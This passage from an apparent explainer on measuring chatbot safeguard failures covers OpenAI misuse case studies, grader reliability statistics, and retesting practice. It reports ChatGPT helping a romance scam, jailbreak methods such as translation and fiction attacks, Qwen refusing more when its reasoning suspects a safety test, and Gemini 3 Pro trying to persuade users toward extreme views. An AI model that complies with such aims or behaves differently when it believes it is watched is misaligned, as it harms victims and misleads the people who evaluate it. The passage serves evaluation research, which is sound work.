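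At the end of October, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI does not say whether ChatGPT edited that report, but says the user had it edit other reports on covert operations. OpenAI later banned the account.

The refused user came back two weeks later with the same aim but a different request, so this was not an overturned refusal. The case does not show whether ChatGPT polished the report. If it did, it helped with a campaign that it had earlier refused to help plan. An editing request can look harmless by itself, so a model might need the earlier conversation to recognise the aim.

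This is the only one of the report's seven case studies that mentions a refusal. Several of the others describe help that continued across many tasks. In one, a group probably based in Cambodia ran a romance scam against men in Indonesia. Its members used ChatGPT to write advertisements and messages to victims, translate between supervisors and workers, and write daily reports on how much money to take from each victim. They also used OpenAI's models through the API to automate part of the conversation.

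OpenAI believes the scam probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, although its evidence comes mainly from what the scammers typed. The case is strong evidence of sustained compliance with a harmful aim. However, OpenAI does not say how many requests ChatGPT refused or how long the accounts stayed active before the ban, so readers can't calculate from the report how consistently ChatGPT helped.

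Another case shows why graders might disagree about which replies to count. A small set of accounts, probably based in China, used ChatGPT to find public information about US officials and write emails inviting people to paid consultations. OpenAI suspected an attempt to recruit the recipients for intelligence purposes, but acknowledged that some requests resembled ordinary recruitment. A grader who saw only one email might reasonably label it harmless.

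OpenAI can't see what users do on other companies' chatbots. Another user in the report, probably in Russia, asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use in Google's Gemini. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement described using locally run models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. If a refused user never returns to ChatGPT, OpenAI can't tell from its logs whether that user gave up or got help elsewhere.

### Two weeks of ordinary use

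Researchers can also collect real conversations before any harm occurs. Jain and Park's study from Penn State and MIT drew on two weeks of ordinary use by 38 people, who were not selected for having been harmed by a chatbot.

The study, however, measured excessive agreement, not harmful compliance. The two may be related, and the Raine family's original lawsuit claims that ChatGPT's agreeableness contributed to Adam's death. But either can occur without the other. For example, a chatbot can praise a bad poem and still refuse to help with a crime.

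A field study of harmful compliance would need many more people. If one user in 1,000 received harmful help in a given fortnight, researchers would need to follow about 3,000 randomly chosen users to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. With 38 users and no cases, the true rate could still be almost 8%. People who know that researchers will read their conversations may also avoid asking for anything harmful, so the study could miss cases that would occur in normal use.

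### How cases come to light

Suppose 400 pupils ask a school's chatbot tutor to write their coursework over a term. The tutor keeps refusing 380 of them and writes the coursework for the other 20, and teachers catch 5 of those 20. If the school then reads only those five pupils' logs, it will find a failure rate of 100%, although the rate across all 400 pupils is 5%.

Court cases have a similar selection bias. The Raine family sued because Adam died, and the lawsuit made parts of his conversations public. People who got help because ChatGPT directed them to it have no reason to sue, and others may have received harmful replies without coming to any harm that their families could trace to a chatbot. The chat logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* have the same bias because all 19 people who provided them had reported psychological harm.

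In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account linked to an 18-year-old who, according to Canadian police, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February. The public learned of the ban only after the shooting. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that automated systems had detected the account, but that OpenAI had not referred the suspect to the police. Judging the monitoring system fairly would also require knowing how many other accounts it flagged for similar reasons and what their users did afterwards.

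Company misuse reports include only the users whom the company's monitoring detected, regardless of how much harm they did. Some of the scams and propaganda campaigns in them can have had little effect. If the monitoring mostly catches obvious requests, the reports will underrepresent people who divide a harmful task into innocent-looking steps.

### What a real-use rate would require

To estimate how often safeguards fail in real use, a company would have to sample conversations that its monitoring did not flag as well as those it did. Imagine a chatbot with a million conversations in a month, of which a classifier flags 2,000. Graders read a random sample from each group:

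| Group | Conversations | Graders read | With harmful compliance | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 998,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 200 |

The estimated rate is 600 in a million, or 0.6 per 1,000 conversations. A company that sampled only flagged conversations would miss a third of the failures. The estimate for unflagged conversations is very uncertain because it rests on two cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 24 to 720 conversations, so the company would have to grade many more unflagged conversations to get a precise total.

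Even a precise rate per 1,000 conversations would not show whether many people got harmful help or a few people got it repeatedly. The 600 conversations could come from 600 users who each got harmful help once, or from 20 users who each got it 30 times. The company would also need to publish how many accounts were affected and how many of them received harmful help in more than one session.

To report on users who return after a refusal, the company would have to choose a follow-up period and say what happened to every refused account. Suppose ChatGPT refuses harmful requests from 1,000 accounts, and OpenAI bans 200 of them at once. Within 30 days, 240 of the other 800 return with the same aim, and 60 get help. The success rate is 25% among those who returned but 6% among all the accounts that ChatGPT refused. The 25% is a better measure of how ChatGPT handles returning users, because the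 6% also reflects bans and people giving up.

Counting accounts is also an imperfect way to count people, because a banned user who opens a new account will look like a new user if OpenAI fails to link the two accounts. In the example, if ten of the banned users had opened new accounts and got help, the true share of refused users who eventually succeeded would be 7% rather than 6%.

The figures OpenAI has published for its mental health updates come from tests that the company designed to be difficult, so a 9% failure rate does not mean that 9% of real conversations about suicide go wrong. OpenAI's February 2026 misuse report describes "a cluster" or "a small set" of banned accounts in several cases, without giving the number of accounts it examined. The Journal's "hundreds" is closer to a count, but calculating a rate would also require knowing how many people used ChatGPT in the same period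 and how many received harmful help.

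## Checking the graders and the test conditions

A grader's mistakes in labelling replies affect the measured failure rate. In large tests the grader is usually another language model, because people can't read tens of thousands of replies. The rate also depends on test conditions that may not match real use or may have changed by the time anyone reads the report.

### What a grader has to decide

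Suppose the pupil asks the tutor for her Hanseatic essay and gets one of three replies. The first is a warm greeting that only repeats her request. The second contains an outline and two finished paragraphs. The third is a complete essay with half the dates wrong. A grader that looks only for refusals would count all three as failures of the safeguard. A grader that measures how much help the pupil got would not count the first. A history teacher might say the third was also of little use to her, although the tutor was plainly willing to break the rule.

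Early tests often relied only on software that searched each reply for typical refusal phrases and counted the attack as a success if it found none. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed how misleading this can be. An earlier paper had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 just from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce that result, they got mostly empty or incoherent text.

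Their own grader, StrongREJECT, gives a refusal a score of 0. It rates any other reply from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is, rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1, and averages them:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A reply that isn't a refusal and gets 3 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores (0.5 + 0.75) / 2, or about 0.63.

To check the grader, Souly and colleagues collected human labels for 1,361 replies, also on a scale from 0 to 1. The phrase search overestimated harm by an average of 0.48, and StrongREJECT by 0.01. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the phrase search tended to rank the attack methods in the opposite order to the human labellers. One reason is that attacks which overcome refusals often make the answers worse. The researchers tried the same attacks on Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests anyway. The attacks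 that worked best against other models' refusals tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers.

The choice of grader still matters as much in 2026. Nguyen and colleagues used three graders to measure translation attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 requests each. The success rate was 96.0% with a phrase search, 62.7% with a trained classifier and 2.7% with a language model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. One of the models had only translated the request back into English in 31 of its 50 final replies. For an attack based on fiction, however, the classifier was stricter than the StrongREJECT grader, finding no successes in 150 cases where the StrongREJECT grader found 56. Nobody checked these graders against independent human labels, so the true rates are uncertain.

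StrongREJECT can't establish whether an answer is accurate, because false instructions can be specific and convincing. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of model graders, deliberately ignored accuracy. They used five levels: explicit refusal, indirect refusal, partial compliance, compliance with reservations and full compliance. They counted anything from partial compliance upwards as harmful, even computer code that wouldn't run. That rule is sensible for deciding whether a chatbot stopped refusing. Estimating how much a user could do with the answer requires an expert, except for harms such as harassment, where the text itself is harmful.

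### How well model graders agree with people

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of replies that two graders label the same way, but it can flatter them when harmful replies are rare. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two model graders from different companies agreed on 95.2% of 250 replies. Each labelled only about 8% of the replies unsafe, so they would have agreed about 85% of the time even if they had handed out those labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

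kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa between the two graders is (0.952 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. One of the graders also had a kappa of 0.86 with a human labeller on a sample of 185 replies that included extra unsafe ones.

People don't agree perfectly with each other either, which limits how well any grader can do. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a test of models that process sound and video, the majority vote of five model graders on whether a reply was harmful had a kappa of 0.78 with the majority vote of three people, compared with 0.84 among the people themselves. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.74 between model graders and people for final replies, at least as high as the agreement between people, but it checked only 80 samples.

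Judging how harmful a reply is is harder than judging whether it is harmful at all. For replies in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, *IndicSafeEval* (2026) found kappas of 0.81 to 0.84 with two labels and lower values with graded scores. *IndicSafe* (2026) used four labels (safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous) on 3,000 replies and found an average kappa of 0.64. Giving partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe", raised it to 0.67. A test that counts partial help separately will therefore have less reliable labels.

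Graders' reliability also depends on the subject. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), model graders recognise explicit violence better than unsafe financial advice, and different graders often label the same reply differently. On mental health counselling, the grader in *MHSafeEval* (2026) agreed with two experts on 77.9% to 86.8% of replies, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. The grader caught more than 91% of the replies the experts considered harmful, so its main weakness was probably flagging harmless ones.

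Published error rates need a careful look at the denominator. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts checked 270 replies, and the paper gives the grader a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%. Both are shares of all 270 replies. The paper's other figures imply roughly these counts:

| | Experts: harmful | Experts: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: harmful | 169 | 10 |
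| Grader: safe | 26 | 65 |

The grader flagged 10 of about 75 safe replies as harmful (13%) and missed 26 of about 195 harmful ones (also 13%). Almost all replies from a chatbot that nearly always refuses would be safe, so a tester estimating the grader's errors on such a chatbot needs the first rate.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that graders performed much worse, mainly because it examined the replies graders are most likely to get wrong. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open-weight models and kept only the replies that a version of StrongREJECT had flagged. People labelled 6,642 of these replies and judged 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) The researchers then tested four other graders on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time. On plain requests, one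 grader was right about 45% of the replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B.

The audit excluded every reply that StrongREJECT had labeled safe. Graders' labels probably match people's on most of those, so the graders' error rate across all replies is probably below half. But an attack success rate is calculated from the number of flagged replies, so errors among flagged replies distort it most.

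### How errors build up over a conversation

Suppose a grader wrongly flags 2% of safe replies, and a chatbot refuses correctly throughout a set of 20-turn conversations. If the errors are independent, the chance that a conversation has no false flags is 0.98^20, or 67%. The tester would report that the safeguards failed in about a third of the conversations, although they never failed. In a single-turn test of the same chatbot with the same grader, the tester would report a failure rate of 2%. The tester could easily mistake the difference for evidence that the chatbot weakens under pressure.

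The errors may not be independent. A grader might wrongly flag every reply in a few conversations because one chatbot tends to discuss a dangerous topic before it declines. If all 400 false flags fell in the same 20 conversations, the false failure rate would again be 2%. Testers can find the actual rate, somewhere between 2% and 33%, only by checking whole conversations.

Repeating a request can uncover real failures, but it also gives weaker graders more chances to be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2, an old open-weight model. With one reply per request, none of their three graders found a success. With 100 replies per request, the phrase search found at least one success for every request, the classifier for 80% of them and the StrongREJECT grader for 50%. One researcher's informal reading put the figure at about 42%.

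Harmful replies that the grader misses distort sustained compliance in the opposite direction. If a grader catches 90% of harmful replies and a chatbot gives ten in a row, the grader has a 0.9^10, or 35%, chance of catching all ten. In the other 65% of such conversations, the chatbot will seem to have refused at least once. The same grader can therefore overstate how easily refusals are overturned and understate how consistently chatbots keep helping afterward.

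A missed failure can even be counted as an overturned refusal. Suppose a chatbot complies from the first reply in 100 conversations. The grader mistakes 10 of those first replies for refusals, then correctly labels about 9 of the 10 second replies as compliance. The tester will count about 9 overturned refusals, even though the chatbot never refused.

### Correcting the count

The most direct remedy is for a person to check the first flagged reply in each conversation and, if the flag was wrong, check the next flagged reply. In the example with 1,000 safe conversations, the reviewer would read about 400 of the 20,000 replies and find that every flag was wrong. This review can't find failures that the grader missed, so the person should also read a random sample of unflagged replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends against stopping a test at the first flag, because several flagged replies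 to the same request are much stronger evidence that at least one is harmful.

A second model grader is cheaper. If two graders each flag 2% of safe replies independently, both will flag only 0.04% of them, and the false failure rate over 20 turns falls from 33% to less than 1%. But real graders tend to make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one grader's accuracy was 54% overall but only 17% on replies that all the others had mislabelled, and the graders sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer. Requiring both graders to flag a reply also hides more real failures. If each grader independently misses 10% of harmful replies, this rule misses 19%. It may be better to have a person review the replies on which the graders disagree. For the two graders that agreed 95.2% of the time, a person would have reviewed 12 of 250 replies.

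Testers can also correct the overall rate without knowing which labels are wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that medical researchers have long used for imperfect diagnostic tests. With the terms used here, it is:

true rate = (observed rate − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate)

The grader's false-flag rate is the share of safe conversations that it flags, and its detection rate is the share of conversations with a real failure that it flags. Suppose these rates are 33% and 95%. If the grader flags 40% of all conversations, the corrected failure rate is (0.40 − 0.33) / (0.95 − 0.33), or about 11%.

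Researchers have to measure a grader's false-flag and detection rates on human-labelled items, and a small set leaves a wide margin of error. Lee and colleagues consider a grader that flags 30% of replies, with a false-flag rate of 30% and a detection rate of 90%. The corrected rate is zero, because false flags alone would account for all the flagged replies. Even with unlimited machine-graded replies, they would need about 200 human-labelled examples to make the confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points.

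The correction also fails when the grader is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the result becomes unstable as the correction's denominator approaches zero. A grader that is right 54% of the time on a balanced set has a denominator of 0.08, so an error of one percentage point in its false-flag rate can shift the corrected result by about 12 points. Testers also cannot safely borrow error rates from another study, because graders' accuracy varies with the attack and with the model that wrote the replies. For a multi-turn test, the human labels should come from complete conversations with the same kind of attacker.

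### When a model notices the test

Even perfect grading measures only what a model does during a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) examines whether a model behaves differently when its written reasoning mentions that the user may be testing it. The researchers chose 55 adversarial requests that were especially likely to prompt such remarks and ran each 500 times on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. GPT-5 mini sorted the results by whether the reasoning mentioned a test of the model's capabilities, such as following instructions, or a test of its safety, such as resisting manipulation.

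| Test mentioned in the reasoning | Share of runs | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| Capabilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| Safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| Unspecified | 4.0% | 77.2% |

Qwen refused far more often when it mentioned a safety test than when it mentioned a capabilities test. When Zhuang and Aranguri gave every request equal weight, compliance was 25% in runs where Qwen mentioned a safety test and 57% in runs where it mentioned a capabilities test (95% interval for the gap, 20 to 42 points).

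The suspicion may not have caused the refusals, because a blatantly harmful request could make a model more likely both to suspect a test and to refuse. To isolate the effect of suspicion, the researchers took reasoning that didn't mention a test, replaced one sentence with a remark about being tested, and let Qwen continue. Two of these remarks, one about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse, led to compliance rates 22 points apart. This is good evidence that the wording matters, but the paper is inconsistent about the effect of remarks about safety tests. According to the results section they raised compliance, but according to the discussion they produced more refusals. The remark about refusing may also have worked as a hint to refuse.

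If real users rarely make Qwen suspect a test, its refusal rate on these requests might be closer to the 35% in runs where it didn't mention a test than to the overall rate of 45%. A tester who reported 45% would then have overstated its safety by about ten points. But these figures come from one model and from requests chosen because they looked like tests, so the gap could be much smaller for ordinary messages. A model can also suspect a test without writing it down, or refuse a real attacker because it mistakes them for a tester.

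Testers sometimes try to fix this by altering a model's internal activity so that it mentions tests less often. When Zhuang and Aranguri did this to Qwen, 38% of the remaining mentions were still about safety tests, compared with 44% before. The drop in total mentions therefore doesn't show how much of the extra caution has gone. The experiment used single requests, so it also doesn't show whether a model grows more suspicious as a user keeps pressing. A tester who can read the model's reasoning could count these mentions at every turn and compare refusal rates with and without them.

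### How quickly results age

In August 2025, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI published a test of whether models would try to persuade someone of a harmful view, such as support for terrorism. The test measures attempts, not whether anyone changes their mind. On the plainly harmful topics, even the most cautious of the leading models tried in about a quarter of cases. FAR.AI sent its findings to Google, which began work on the problem for future models, according to *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*.

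Six months later, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade in fewer than 10% of cases. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did so in nearly all of them, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A customer who relied on the 2025 results, or who assumed that newer models were safer, would have badly misjudged Gemini 3 Pro. The 2026 results are now out of date too, since all three newer models have successors.

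Google's models showed no steady trend either. The rate rose and fell sharply between successive releases of Gemini Pro, some of which Google has since withdrawn. Gemini 3 Flash did better than Gemini 3 Pro, although the Flash models in the previous generation did worse than the Pro models.

Changing the settings made as much difference as changing the release. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was about 90% on low reasoning and about 25% on high reasoning, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero on both. When Kowal and colleagues removed two sentences from the instructions, one describing a research study and the other urging the model to try hard, Gemini's rate was still 75%. The finding that Gemini 3 Pro had a serious weakness holds under these changes, but a rate of 25% in a later test wouldn't by itself show that Google had fixed it.

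### What a fair retest needs

A retest is fair if nothing important has changed except the model or safeguard under study. The table lists what testers need to record and what they might otherwise mistake for a change in the model.

| Record | Possible false explanation for a new result |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, and whether the tester used the API or the finished product | Two different models share a name, or the product adds its own filters |
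| Reasoning level, system prompt and other settings | The second tester chose a more cautious setting |
| Date and time of every conversation | The company updated the product partway through |
| Account type, country, stated age, and any warnings or suspensions | The company applies stricter rules to some users |
| Memory, chat history and custom instructions | The chatbot used information from an earlier session |
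| Grader's version, instructions and threshold for harm | The second grader was stricter |

Nguyen and colleagues recommend a similar but more technical list for language models in general. It also includes the limit on replies, the rule for stopping, and failed calls and retries. They want testers to keep every message and reply in order. Their list leaves out account type and memory, probably because neither matters for a model that researchers run on their own computers.

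Missing details can prevent a retest. On BlueDot Impact's blog, a participant in one of its AI safety courses writes that they planned to repeat a 2025 study of attacks written in verse, but found too little detail in the paper, so they reproduced FAR.AI's test instead.

Account records matter because suspensions can change the sample. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because companies update them without notice, and partly because sending harmful requests often led to account suspensions, which could interrupt a test and bias its results. The audit therefore does not show how well graders handle replies from the most widely used chatbots.

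Saved replies also let a tester distinguish a change in the chatbot from a change in the grader. Suppose a 2025 test measured a failure rate of 30%, and a 2026 test with a new grader measured 15%. If the new grader also gives 15% on the saved 2025 replies, there is no evidence that the chatbot improved. If it gives 30% on them, the improvement is probably real. If the company still offers the old version, the tester can also run both versions in the same week, with the same accounts, settings and grader.

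A replay like OpenAI's can't reproduce a test in which people adapt to the chatbot's replies. The record of such a test should also include how much time the testers had and how experienced they were.
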